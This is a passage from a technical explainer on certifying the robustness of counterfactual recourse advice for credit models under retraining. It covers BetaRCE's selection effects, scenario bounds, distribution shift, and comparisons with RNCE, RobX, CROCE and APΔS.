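4. If none passes, move outward to the next layer and sample again, until at least one passes.
5. Return the passing point closest to the base counterfactual.

The halving in step 2 makes the search less likely to overlook a closer solution. As printed, though, the step runs forever if the base counterfactual and everything close to it pass, because each smaller ball also contains passing points. A bank should therefore check the base counterfactual first and return it if it passes. In that case the ensemble isn't used to choose the point, so the earlier error rates apply.

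Otherwise, the search may test many candidates. Kostrzewa and Zięba sampled 100 points per step for up to 100 steps, so a search for one applicant could test about 10,000 candidates. Only one of their 3,093 searches ran out of steps. They used the same 32 models to evaluate every candidate.

### Selection and the posterior

A bank that tests thousands of candidates on 32 models and reports one on which all the models agree resembles a drug company that tests many compounds and reports the best result. The statistician Philip Dawid set out a Bayesian defence of this practice in 1994. He argued that because a posterior is "already fully conditioned on the data", it is the same whether someone chose the quantity in advance or after seeing the results.

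The defence applies to a posterior that uses all the data. The bank's data include the ensemble's results at every candidate, but Algorithm 1 uses only the count at the candidate being checked. The defence therefore covers Algorithm 1 only if the other results carry no further information about p at that candidate.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, shows what this requires by simulating groups of ten drugs, each with a true effect and a noisy measurement of it. In 500 runs he picks a drug at random, and in another 500 he picks the one with the highest measurement. If the true effects are independent draws from a known distribution, selection doesn't change what a given measurement implies about the true effect. The slope relating the two is 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the selected ones, against a theoretical value of 0.2. But if the ten drugs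 belong to a class whose average effect is uncertain, the two slopes differ clearly. The other nine measurements then help to estimate the class average, so ignoring them changes the answer. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) reports that Dawid, Senn, and Mandel and Rinott all say the apparent immunity to selection comes from independent priors.

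For BetaRCE, independence would mean that knowing p at one candidate would not help the bank estimate p at the candidate next to it. Under independent Jeffreys priors, each candidate has a 6.4 percent chance of a p above 0.99. A hundred candidates would then have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one such point, even if they all lay within a few pounds of the base counterfactual. A bank that believed this would have no reason to search further out.

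A more sensible joint prior would have p rise with income, but it would conflict with Algorithm 1, which starts from the same Jeffreys prior at every point. Suppose p at £47,000 is never lower than p at £45,000, and both have a prior mean of 0.5. The difference between them is then never negative and has a mean of zero, so it must be zero, which means the extra income has no effect on p.

Independent priors would not be enough anyway, because the candidates also share their models. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, describes a closer parallel in which someone splits 200 measurements of one treatment at random into ten groups of 20 and reports the group with the highest mean. A Bayesian has to allow for this selection, because all ten groups carry information about the same true effect. Two incomes £10 apart are much more like these groups than like two different drugs.

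One way to correct for selection is to divide the likelihood by the probability that the result would have been selected. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) does this for what it calls a "fixed" parameter, one whose distribution stays the same under selection. Suppose a bank settles on £45,000 and keeps training ensembles of 32 models until it gets a unanimous one. The corrected likelihood is p³²/p³² = 1, so the posterior equals the prior. The unanimous count gives no information about p, because the bank would eventually get a unanimous ensemble for any p above zero.

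BetaRCE is less extreme because it keeps the models and moves the point, which usually changes p. Even so, Rasines and Young (2020) argue in *Bayesian selective inference* that Bayesian statements about selected quantities generally need adjusting to be approximately right over repeated samples. Dawid himself, responding to Senn's 2013 post, warned that selection by optimisation can make a posterior much more sensitive to the prior. A bank that can't defend a joint prior over all the candidates can instead calculate how often the search returns a point whose true p is below δ.

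### One feature

Suppose income is the only feature and each model approves everyone at or above a cut-off, which differs between models. Then p at a given income is the share of admissible models whose cut-off is no higher than that income. If the check requires all k models to agree, an exact search that starts below all k cut-offs stops at the highest one.

The search stops too early only if all k cut-offs lie below the income at which p equals δ. Each cut-off does so with probability δ, so

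P(true p at the returned income is below δ) = δ^k.

For 32 models and a required level of 0.9, the worst-case error rate is 3.4 percent, the same as for a point fixed in advance with p just under 0.9. Searching therefore doesn't raise the worst-case rate, whether the bank checks ten incomes or 10,000. If any income with p below 0.9 passes, every higher income passes too, so checking more incomes doesn't create more chances for error. The same reasoning applies to checks that allow dissent. With 38 models and one dissent allowed, the search stops at the second-highest cut-off and the error rate is 9.5 percent, as before.

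In the earlier example of normally distributed cut-offs, p reaches 0.9 at an income of about £45,540. The median income that the search returns is about £45,910, where p is 0.98.

The search does affect the applicant's predicted chance of approval. The next model refuses her only if its cut-off is higher than all 32 in the ensemble. Each of the 33 cut-offs is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of refusal is 1/33, or 3.0 percent. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/33, or 1.5 percent, which is half the true figure. The uniform prior is almost right, at 1/34, or 2.9 percent.

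### Several features and linear models

A search that can change several features has more ways to find a point that suits this particular ensemble. Suppose every model is linear and approves an applicant when a weighted sum of her features exceeds a cut-off. Each model's acceptance region is then a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The points that all k models approve form the overlap of k half-spaces. This overlap is convex, so finding the nearest point in it is a convex program with k random constraints.

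Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, study what happens when someone optimises under a random sample of constraints and then meets a new constraint from the same distribution. In the notation used here, their theorem limits the probability that the returned point has a p below δ to at most

the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(k, i) (1 − δ)^i δ^(k−i),

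where d is the number of features that the search can change and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k models. With one feature, the sum reduces to δ^k.

The proof relies on "support constraints", those whose removal would change the solution. A problem in d dimensions has at most d of them. Campi and Garatti state the result for a linear objective, and the usual way of rewriting a distance as a linear objective adds a variable. The limit is still d here, rather than d + 1, because at most d flat boundaries can determine the nearest point.

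The sum also equals the probability that fewer than d of k models dissent at a point with p = δ. Letting the search change d features therefore has the same worst-case error rate as fixing the point in advance and certifying it despite up to d − 1 dissents.

| Features the search can change | Upper bound on false certification with 32 models, δ = 0.9 | Unanimous models needed to keep the bound at or below 5% |
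|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 29 |
| 2 | 15.6% | 46 |
| 3 | 36.7% | 61 |
| 8 | 98.8% | 129 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | about 275 |

With eight features, the theorem gives almost no assurance about 32 unanimous models. Kostrzewa and Zięba's version of HELOC has 20 features, but d counts only those that the search can change. A bank that holds all but two features fixed therefore needs 46 models, however many features the models use.

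A similar argument bounds the applicant's chance of refusal. A new model rejects the returned point only if that model would be a support constraint in the enlarged ensemble of k + 1 models. At most d of those models can be support constraints, and the new model is as likely as any other to be one, so the chance of refusal is at most d/(k + 1). For k = 32, this bound is 6 percent with two features and 24 percent with eight.

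These figures are upper limits, because the theorem is exact only for "fully supported" problems, in which exactly d constraints determine the solution. Campi and Garatti illustrate the difference with 1,650 random points in a plane. Finding the narrowest strip or the smallest disk that contains all the points involves choosing three variables. The strip problem is fully supported, so the formula gives its exact error probability. Two points at opposite ends of a diameter sometimes determine the disk, so the formula gives only an upper limit for the disk problem.

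The search for a counterfactual is often more like the disk. If retraining shifts the boundary without turning it much, the ensemble's boundaries are nearly parallel and the outermost one usually determines the nearest point by itself. The problem is then close to the one-feature case, even if the search can change 20 features. The error rate approaches the bound when d boundaries usually meet in a corner that faces the base counterfactual. A bank can remove each model in turn and search again to count how many determine its solution, but it can't simply substitute this count for d, because the count comes from the same random ensemble.

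The theorem also assumes that the search finds the exact nearest point. Growing Spheres instead returns a sampled point, usually a little inside the overlap. This often adds some margin, but the formula is then an approximation rather than a strict guarantee.

### Neural networks

A neural network's acceptance region can have curved edges, holes and separate pieces. The overlap of 32 such regions need not be convex, and more than d networks may determine its nearest point. The scenario bound therefore doesn't apply, even with a single feature.

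As an extreme example, suppose each retrained network refuses applicants in narrow bands that cover 15 percent of all incomes, and the bands fall in different places for each network. The true p is then 0.85 at every income, so no income should be certified for 0.9. At any one income, all 32 networks approve with probability 0.85³², or 0.55 percent. If the bank checks 1,000 incomes that are far enough apart to give independent results, it has a 99.6 percent chance of finding at least one unanimous approval and certifying an income that is no safer than the others.

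Real networks trained on similar data should have much more in common than this, but we can't tell from the mathematics how much more. When Stępka and colleagues sampled bootstrap models and tested the returned counterfactuals on fresh ones, 85 to 88 percent of the fresh models agreed on average, short of the required 90 percent. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's test, the averages were 97 to 99 percent. Both results already reflect any harm from the search.

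A cruder bound holds for every kind of model. If a candidate's p is below δ, the chance that all k models approve it is below δ^k. With m candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate passes is therefore at most m × δ^k. For 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.9, this bound falls below 5 percent when k is 116, and ten times as many candidates would require about 22 more models.

This calculation requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the ensemble. Growing Spheres meets this requirement if the bank sets the starting radius in advance and skips the halving step. The models' results then determine when the search stops, but not which points it samples.

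### One ensemble for all applicants

In the one-feature case, every applicant whose base counterfactual fails the check gets the same target, which is the highest cut-off in the ensemble. If 1,000 applicants get this target, the expected number of false certificates is 34. But the number in any one round is either zero or 1,000, because the applicants all share one target. If the bank drew a separate ensemble for each applicant, the number would nearly always be between 20 and 50.

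A 5 percent error rate therefore doesn't mean 5 percent of this year's applicants hold false certificates. With more features, applicants approach the decision boundary at different places, so an ensemble that is misleading for one group may be sound for another. The number of false certificates then varies less than in the one-feature case, but still more than with separate ensembles.

In their experiments, Kostrzewa and Zięba treat each base model as one replicate, however many counterfactuals they test under it, because all those results depend on the same model. A bank should likewise treat 1,000 certificates from one ensemble as a single trial of its certification procedure.

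The cruder bound can cover all the applicants together. With 10,000 candidates for each of 1,000 applicants, m is 10 million, and requiring 182 models to agree unanimously keeps the chance of any false certificate at or below 5 percent. However, a point with p = 0.99 passes this check only 16 percent of the time, and many applicants would therefore have to make larger changes.

### Checking with fresh models

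The bank can avoid most of these difficulties by searching with one ensemble and checking the result with another. After the search picks a point, the bank applies Algorithm 1 or the Clopper–Pearson limit to models that the search did not use. The earlier error rates then apply for any type of model and any number of features or candidates, so 29 fresh models that all agree are enough to certify 0.9 with an error rate of at most 5 percent. APΔS, a rival method in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, also draws an independent sample after choosing its counterfactual.

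Training 29 more models one after another would take the bank almost ten days, at eight hours per model. It can reuse these models to check every applicant, as long as the check results never influence a search. Alternatively, it could keep a pool of 61 models and, for each applicant, randomly assign 32 to the search and 29 to the check. Either way, applicants share models, so the errors in their estimates are still correlated.

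A bigger drawback is that many searched points will fail the second check. In the one-feature case, the returned income passes only if the highest of all 61 cut-offs belongs to one of the 32 search models, which has probability 32/61, or 52 percent. Searching with 100 models raises this to 100/129, or 78 percent, but gives applicants a higher target. If the bank keeps 32 search models and uses 46 fresh ones, it can allow one fresh model to reject the point, and the pass rate is 66 percent.

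### When the point fails

If the second ensemble rejects the point, the bank may resume the search until it finds one that both ensembles accept. The search would then have used the second ensemble to choose the point, so that ensemble's agreement would no longer be independent evidence.

The bank can instead withhold the certificate and give the applicant the new count, which the search has not inflated. If 28 of the 29 fresh models approve her, the predictive probability under the Jeffreys prior is 28.5/30, or 95 percent. She may consider that good enough to act on.

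The bank can also merge the two ensembles, search again and train a third ensemble for the new check. Each attempt gives the bank another chance to issue a false certificate, so three attempts at 5 percent each can produce a total error rate of about 14 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the bank can decide in advance to make at most two attempts and allow 2.5 percent for each. Each check then needs 36 unanimous fresh models.

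The bank can also prepare fallback points before it looks at the second ensemble's results. Suppose the search returns £45,910. The bank lists £47,000, £46,500, £46,000 and £45,910, and checks them in that order with the same 29 fresh models. It stops at the first failure and gives the applicant the last income that passed.

This procedure needs no correction for the number of points, because the bank can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first inadequate income on its list, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. The limit holds even if p doesn't rise steadily along the list, so the method also works for neural networks and for points along a line through several features. If an applicant's searched target of £45,910 fails, the bank may still be able to certify £46,000 without training more models.

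## What if the real replacement comes from outside the sampled space?

Checking with fresh models corrects for the search, but those models still come from the same admissible model space as the first ensemble. A certificate applies only to p under that distribution. If the bank's next model comes from somewhere else, the applicant's risk of refusal can be much higher than 1 − δ, even if the bank did every step correctly. Training more models from the same space only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong p.

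### What the choice of space settles

The user decides which settings vary, and everything else stays as it is in the base model. The approval threshold is easy to forget, because the bank can change it without retraining. In the earlier table of 20 retrained models, 19 gave counterfactual B a score of 0.60, so its p was 0.95 at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.65, none of the 20 models approves B.

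The user also decides how often each setting occurs, sometimes without noticing. Stępka and colleagues sampled their architecture space uniformly, using networks with 64 to 256 neurons per layer. Another engineer might read the same range as a choice between three common sizes, 64, 128 and 256. Suppose a counterfactual holds under 95 percent of networks with up to 128 neurons per layer and 85 percent of wider ones. If every whole number from 64 to 256 is equally likely, about 66 percent of the networks are wider than 128, and p = 0.34 × 0.95 + 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.88. If the three sizes are equally likely, p = 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 0.92. Only the second p meets a required level of 0.9, although both spaces would be described as 64 to 256 neurons per layer.

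A bank can allow for changes it hasn't sampled by giving them a total probability, ε. Even if the advice always fails after such a change, it holds overall with probability at least (1 − ε) × p, where p is the probability that it holds after a change within the sampled space. With ε = 0.05, a certificate for 0.9 supports an overall level of 0.855. To support 0.9 overall, the bank has to certify 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947, which takes 36 unanimous models under the Jeffreys prior, compared with 18 to certify 0.9. If ε is 0.1 or more, no certificate for the sampled space can support 0.9 overall.

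### Old records and new applicants

Every model in a bootstrap space is trained on records from the original training set. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 percent of those records and repeats others. These models show how much the decision depends on which of the original applicants were sampled, but not how it would change with applicants from a different population. For example, if all the records come from years of low unemployment, no bootstrap sample will include defaults from a recession.

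In the running example, retrained cut-offs have a standard deviation of £500 around £44,900, and a search with 32 models typically returns an income of £45,910, where the chance of approval, p, is 0.98. If a recession raises every future cut-off by £1,000, p at that income falls to 0.51. The bank's ensemble predates the recession, so all 32 models still agree and the bound is still 0.942.

The advice can also cause a shift. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that favours programmers who are active on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many may use tools that generate activity automatically, and the next model will give that activity no weight. König and colleagues also fitted a causal model to real data on college grades, then simulated applicants who followed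 standard counterfactual advice. After the admissions model was retrained on data that included these applicants, their acceptance rate was nearly 80 percent lower.

The researchers had made a symptom of ability easier to change than a cause, which favours this result. Advice to change only causes kept its acceptance rate. Raising income should be safer in this respect, because a higher income makes a loan easier to repay. But a bank can't measure the effect of its advice by resampling old records, because nobody in them had followed it.

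Applicants' circumstances can change too. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, kept the model fixed and found in simulations that even robust advice failed more often as population trends grew stronger. This matters here because p refers to one exact set of inputs, although the study isn't evidence about replacement models. If the applicant reaches £45,000 while inflation pushes up her debts, the bank will assess a set of inputs it never checked.

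### Transfer between seeds, architectures and resampled data

To measure the effect of sampling from the wrong space, Stępka and colleagues ran BetaRCE with models from one of their three spaces and tested the resulting counterfactuals on models from another, at δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95. BetaRCE started from counterfactuals found by either Growing Spheres or DiCE, a method that generates several different counterfactuals for each person. The table gives the average share of test models that still produced the desired class.

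| Sampled space | Tested space | Starting from Growing Spheres | Starting from DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Seed | 0.923 | 0.930 |
| Architecture | Bootstrap | 0.865 | 0.875 |
| Bootstrap | Architecture | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| Bootstrap | Seed | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Seed | Architecture | 0.927 | 0.929 |
| Seed | Bootstrap | 0.866 | 0.805 |

The averages are above 0.9 except when the test models come from bootstrap samples. The worst result, 0.805, means that 19.5 percent of test models refused, when the user had asked for at most 10 percent.

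Sampling from the wrong space explains only part of that shortfall. When the sampled and replacement models were both bootstrap models, BetaRCE scored 0.877 with Growing Spheres and 0.847 with DiCE, still below 0.9. Sampling models that differed only in seed lowered those scores by about 1 percentage point with Growing Spheres and 4 with DiCE. Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds don't hold outside the sampled space, but conclude that BetaRCE generalizes well in practice. That conclusion is fair for changes of seed and architecture, but a bank that expects its training data to change shouldn't rely on an ensemble that varies only the seed.

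These results also show how much the weights matter. With DiCE and seed-only sampling, the average was 0.918 under new seeds and 0.805 under bootstrap retraining. For a counterfactual with these rates, p drops below 0.9 if more than about 16 percent of retrainings use resampled data.

A bank whose staff can't agree on the weights can require a separate certificate for each space. If p is at least 0.9 in every space, it is at least 0.9 under any mixture of them. The bank doesn't need to correct for multiple checks, because a counterfactual that falls short in one space still has to pass the check for that space. With the Clopper–Pearson limit, three spaces require 87 fresh models, 29 for each space, and all of them must agree. This stricter test also rejects more good counterfactuals. One with p = 0.99 in all three spaces passes only 42 percent of the time.

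### Eight kinds of change

Kostrzewa and Zięba's September 2026 comparison is a much broader test, covering four datasets (Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and HELOC) with five base networks on each. Every base network has 200 changed versions, 25 for each of the eight kinds of change, and none of them was used in the search. BetaRCE used its own 32 bootstrap models, with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95.

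BetaRCE's counterfactuals stayed valid under more than 91 percent of the held-out models for every combination of dataset and kind of change. Averaged over all eight kinds, the figure was 97.0 percent on Breast Cancer, 97.1 on Wine Quality, 97.8 on HELOC and 99.3 on Diabetes.

The next table shows how often each kind of replacement disagreed with the base network on test cases, averaged across the datasets.

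| Kind of change | What changed | Disagreement with base network |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resampled training set | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Network width and depth | 4.69% |
| New initialization | Random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1 to 10 percent of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Optimizer, learning rate and weight decay | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Up to a fifth more training records | 2.18% |
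| Data deletion | 1 to 10 percent of training records removed | 1.87% |
| Small parameter changes | Slight random changes to the network's weights | 0.95% |

BetaRCE had sampled from the kind of change that altered the most predictions, so the other seven kinds were milder on average, which probably helps explain the good results. In the experiments by Stępka and colleagues, too, bootstrap ensembles transferred well to new seeds and architectures, while transfer in the other direction was worse.

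APΔS samples small changes to the network's weights, the mildest kind of change. On the Breast Cancer dataset, its counterfactuals survived 94 percent of these changes but only 11 percent of new initializations. A bank that is unsure how its model will change should therefore sample the most disruptive change it considers plausible. The disagreement rate is only a rough guide to how disruptive a change is, because two kinds of change with similar rates can invalidate different counterfactuals, as Kostrzewa and Zięba warn.

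Even this evaluation leaves out some ordinary updates. Only new initialization changed the base network's starting weights, so no replacement combined a new seed with new data, as real retraining often would. The added records came from a random split of the same dataset, so the evaluation did not test a shift in the population.

Robustness also has to be weighed against the size of the change a method requires. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured distance as the average change per feature, relative to that feature's typical spread in the training data. They compared BetaRCE with RNCE, which certifies against a range of weight changes, and with two settings of RobX, which searches for points around which the base model's score is stable. Each cell gives the share of held-out models that still agreed, followed by the distance.

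| Dataset | BetaRCE | RNCE | RobX, balanced | RobX, robustness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 97.0%, 1.860 | 98.5%, 1.571 | 99.9%, 1.917 | 100.0%, 2.616 |
| Diabetes | 99.3%, 1.132 | 97.9%, 1.336 | 100.0%, 1.358 | 100.0%, 2.316 |
| Wine Quality | 97.1%, 0.528 | 98.9%, 0.857 | 99.9%, 0.802 | 100.0%, 1.300 |
| HELOC | 97.8%, 0.920 | 99.2%, 0.948 | 100.0%, 0.959 | 100.0%, 1.367 |

BetaRCE required the smallest changes on three of the four datasets. Its advantage was large on Wine Quality, where balanced RobX's changes were 52 percent larger. On HELOC, balanced RobX removed nearly all the failures with changes only 4 percent larger. On Breast Cancer, RNCE required smaller changes than BetaRCE and was more robust.

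All these replacements were neural networks, but a bank may switch to another type of model. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran BetaRCE with seven classifiers, including a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. On average, its counterfactuals were valid for 75 percent of the classifiers on the census income dataset Adult, 77 percent on HELOC, 59 percent on Compas and 29 percent on Blood.

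These low scores suggest that BetaRCE often returned counterfactuals that fell short of p = 0.9, not that certificates transfer badly. The same seven classifiers served as both the admissible space and the test. If all seven are equally likely, a counterfactual needs the agreement of every one to reach p = 0.9, since six out of seven is 0.857. Counterfactuals that truly met that level would therefore have scored 100 percent.

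### Replacements trained on separate records

BetaRCE did worse in an April 2026 comparison by Kostrzewa and colleagues, who were introducing their own method, CROCE. They split each dataset into a training set (40 percent), a separate pool (40 percent) and a test set (20 percent). They ran BetaRCE with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95 and tested its counterfactuals on two groups of 30 replacement models. They trained each model in the first group on the full training set plus a bootstrap sample from the pool, as if the bank had added new records to its old ones. They trained the second group only on bootstrap samples from the pool, as if the bank had discarded its old records.

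| Dataset and model | BetaRCE, old and new records | BetaRCE, new records only | CROCE at γ = 0.7, new records only | CROCE at γ = 0.9, new records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.972 | 0.855 | 0.902 | 0.994 |
| HELOC, neural network | 0.927 | 0.792 | 0.929 | 0.977 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.946 | 0.797 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 0.985 | 0.903 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

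BetaRCE's robustness stayed above 0.9 when the replacement models' training data included the old records. When neural networks were trained only on new records, it fell to 0.855 on Diabetes and 0.792 on HELOC. An applicant in the HELOC case would face a 21 percent chance of refusal on average, about twice what the user had agreed to accept.

CROCE averages the scores of its 40 models for each training record, then searches with a conditional normalizing flow instead of the ensemble. This generative model estimates how common an input is among records with a given average score. To advise an applicant, CROCE looks for a small change that leads to a point at least as typical as the median training record, at an average score of γ or higher. The user can change γ without retraining.

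The higher scores partly reflect larger changes. On HELOC with neural networks, the total change across features was 1.859 for BetaRCE, 2.195 for CROCE at γ = 0.7 and 3.245 at γ = 0.9. On Diabetes, however, CROCE at γ = 0.7 beat BetaRCE by about 5 percentage points with almost the same total change (0.632 against 0.622).

CROCE's 40 models were also trained on data from the original training set, so the replacements again came from outside the sampled space. CROCE favors typical inputs, which may have helped, because models tend to disagree less where records are plentiful. Tan and colleagues found this pattern among their seven classifiers, clearly on Adult and less consistently on HELOC.

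However, CROCE has no formal guarantee, and its search never checks whether the base model or the ensemble gives the final point the desired class. Kostrzewa and colleagues note that even validity depends on how well calibrated the flow is. On Diabetes with γ = 0.9 and logistic regression, 1.2 percent of CROCE's counterfactuals failed under the base model. A bank could use CROCE to find a point and then run Algorithm 1 on it with fresh models, but the certificate would still depend on the space those models came from.

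### Why the two evaluations differ

The clearest difference is in the replacements' training data. In the April study, both tests used the same base networks and BetaRCE counterfactuals, and only the replacements changed. Training the replacements without the old records lowered the score by 12 percentage points on Diabetes and 14 on HELOC. The September study had no comparable test, because its replacements were always trained mainly on the base network's training records.

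The income example shows why this matters even if the population stays the same. Bootstrap models scatter around the base model's cut-off with a standard deviation of £500. But the base model's cut-off also depends on which applicants happened to be in its training data, and if the bootstrap works as intended, that error has a standard deviation of about £500 too. A model trained on a bootstrap sample from a separate, equally large pool therefore differs from the base model because of chance in the original sample, in the new pool and in the resampling. These three sources are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is about √3 × £500, or £866.

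At £45,910, the average chance of approval is then 0.88 instead of 0.98. If the replacement trains on the old and new records together, its cut-off should be roughly halfway between the cut-offs from each set alone, so the standard deviation of the difference halves to £433 and the chance is 0.99. A certificate from bootstrap models can therefore greatly overstate the chance of approval if the bank replaces all its data, and slightly understate it if the bank keeps the old records and adds new ones.

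The separate pool doesn't account for the whole gap. Even when the replacements kept the old records, BetaRCE scored 0.927 on HELOC in the April study, compared with 0.978 in the September study. Both studies trained their base networks on about 4,150 HELOC records, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, but the networks themselves may. Kostrzewa and Zięba used two layers of 32 neurons, while Kostrzewa and colleagues tuned the networks automatically for each split of the data. Larger networks can change more between retrainings. Stępka and colleagues used three layers of 128 neurons and reached only 0.880 on HELOC even when they sampled and tested the same bootstrap space, although they also had fewer records.

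Shared starting weights probably raised the September scores as well, since BetaRCE's 32 models started from the same weights as most of the replacements. But BetaRCE stayed above 91 percent even for replacements with new starting weights, so this can't be the whole explanation either. The April paper doesn't specify which models BetaRCE sampled, and neither study varied these factors one at a time. For a bank, the 97 to 99 percent is therefore best read as a result for small networks that keep most of their old data.

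### What to record about the space

Kostrzewa and Zięba argue that anyone claiming robustness should identify the changed models, or the process that produces them, before giving a score. They recommend measuring the size of the changes from the models' outputs, using the share of predictions that differ and the average difference in predicted probability.

Distances between network weights are a poor substitute. On the Breast Cancer dataset, small updates changed no weight by more than 0.008, while bootstrap models with new starting weights differed from the base network by more than 0.62 in at least one weight. Networks whose weights differ that much can still make similar predictions.

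For the loan example, a bank's record might look like this.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| What varies | Seed and bootstrap sample, both redrawn for every model |
| What stays fixed | Three layers of 128 neurons, approval threshold of 0.5 |
| Weights | All bootstrap samples and seeds equally likely |
| Data | Applications from January 2024 to June 2026, none from people who had followed the bank's advice |
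| Size of change | Sampled models disagree with the base model on 3 to 6 percent of 2,000 test cases, with an average probability difference of 0.04 |
| Models used | 32 to search, 29 others to check |
| Not covered | Recession, complete replacement of the training data, new type of classifier, new threshold |

The bank can use this record when it retrains. If the new model comes from the sampled space, the chance that it disagrees with the base model more often than any of the 32 search models does is at most 1 in 33. A disagreement rate of 9 percent would therefore be a strong sign that the replacement came from outside. An ordinary rate wouldn't prove that it came from inside, because the boundary may have moved only where there are few applicants. If the bank has also kept the counterfactuals it issued, it can run the new model on each of them and warn the applicants whose advice no longer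 holds.

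## How does this compare with other guarantees?

BetaRCE's certificate covers only the kinds of model that the bank sampled, and the bank has to train every model in the sample. Several other methods avoid this training, and some guarantee that all the allowed models will agree, rather than 90 percent of them. To compare the methods, a bank needs to know which changes each one allows for, what it guarantees about them, and how much computation it needs.

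### Every weight change inside a box

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, let every weight of the base model move by up to a fixed amount, r, in either direction, so the allowed models fill a box around the base model in weight space. A counterfactual passes only if every model in the box gives it the desired class.

One of their example models is linear and approves an applicant when −x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. At the point (0.7, 0.9), this sum is 0.2. If each weight can change by up to r, the sum can fall by at most r × (0.7 + 0.9) = 1.6r, so the applicant is still approved for any r up to 0.125.

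For a neural network, the calculation carries ranges instead of single numbers from layer to layer. Jiang and colleagues find the lowest possible output with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. The resulting range includes every output that an allowed model can give, but may also include outputs that none can give. Passing the test therefore proves that a counterfactual is valid under every allowed model, but a counterfactual may fail and still be valid under all of them. Their search method, RNCE, looks for counterfactuals near existing records and returns only points that pass.

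This guarantee is stronger than BetaRCE's, but it can rule out points that most users would accept. In the linear example with r = 0.2, the sum can fall to −0.12, so (0.7, 0.9) fails. If all the models in the box are equally likely, only 7 percent of them refuse the applicant, so a user who requires a level of 0.9 would keep the point.

The bank also has to choose r, and ordinary retraining may exceed it. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) generated 50 interval-certified counterfactuals for each of four datasets, then retrained each network after doubling its training data.

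| Dataset | Certified weight change | Largest weight change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| no2 (air pollution) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| SBA (small-business loans) | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 |

Every retrained network was outside its box, so the certificates did not cover it, but all 200 counterfactuals remained valid. This is encouraging evidence about the advice, though it comes from only one retrained network per dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute RNCE's good results in their experiments to the retraining procedures they used, not to the certificate. A different way of retraining could invalidate the same advice without contradicting the guarantee.

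### Why exact checking is hard

Marzari and colleagues prove that no fast method can check every case exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. Each choice of weights in the box represents one way to set the formula's variables to true or false, and some allowed network refuses the applicant exactly when some setting makes the formula true. A fast exact check of counterfactuals would therefore also give a fast way to tell whether a formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

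The 2024 paper calls the problem NP-complete, while the abstract of the journal version, *Probabilistically robust counterfactual explanations under model changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2026), calls it NP-hard. The labels fit different questions. The NP-completeness theorem is about whether the box contains a model that refuses the applicant. If it does, one such model is a short proof, which anyone can verify by running the model once, and NP-completeness requires a short proof of this kind. Checking robustness means answering the opposite question, whether every model in the box approves her. That is just as hard, but nobody knows of a short proof that always works for "yes", so "NP-hard" is the right label for it.

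This result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a bank can still check a small network exactly, as the interval methods do.

### Sampling from the box

Marzari and colleagues' own method, APΔS, draws random weight changes from the box and accepts the counterfactual only if all the resulting networks give the desired class, so it does not guarantee that class for every model in the box. The number of draws follows from the zero-failure formula behind the Clopper–Pearson limit, so a level of 0.9 with 95 percent confidence requires the same 29 models as before.

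Because a draw only adds random numbers to existing weights, the method can afford much stricter settings. Marzari and colleagues use a level of 0.995 and a confidence of 0.999, which gives

n = ln(0.001) / ln(0.995) = 1,378.1.

They draw 1,378 networks, one fewer than the formula requires, which makes no practical difference. They also give the permitted share of failures as 0.05, but it is 1 − 0.995 = 0.005, so the guarantee is ten times as strict as they state.

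APΔS can also look for the largest box in which a counterfactual passes. It starts with r = 0.0001, doubles r until the counterfactual fails on a sampled network, and then narrows down the answer by repeated halving. If the first failure comes at r = 0.4096, the search tests about 24 boxes and runs some 33,000 networks. On the Diabetes data, this took about 0.01 seconds for a network with 81 parameters. In a 2025 preprint of the journal version, Marzari and colleagues applied the method to TabNet, a type of network for tables of data, and it took 5.2 seconds for a network with 30,992 parameters.

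Testing many boxes weakens the stated confidence. Each box that falls short of the level has up to a 0.1 percent chance of passing, so the chance of at least one wrong pass in 24 tests could be as high as 2.4 percent. A bank that wants 99.9 percent confidence in the final answer can test the chosen box again with fresh draws.

Sampling certifies larger boxes than the interval method because it allows rare failures. For one set of Diabetes counterfactuals, the average certified r was 0.11 with exact optimisation and 0.17 with APΔS at its strict settings. When Marzari and colleagues lowered both the level and the confidence to 0.6, the APΔS average rose to 2.46.

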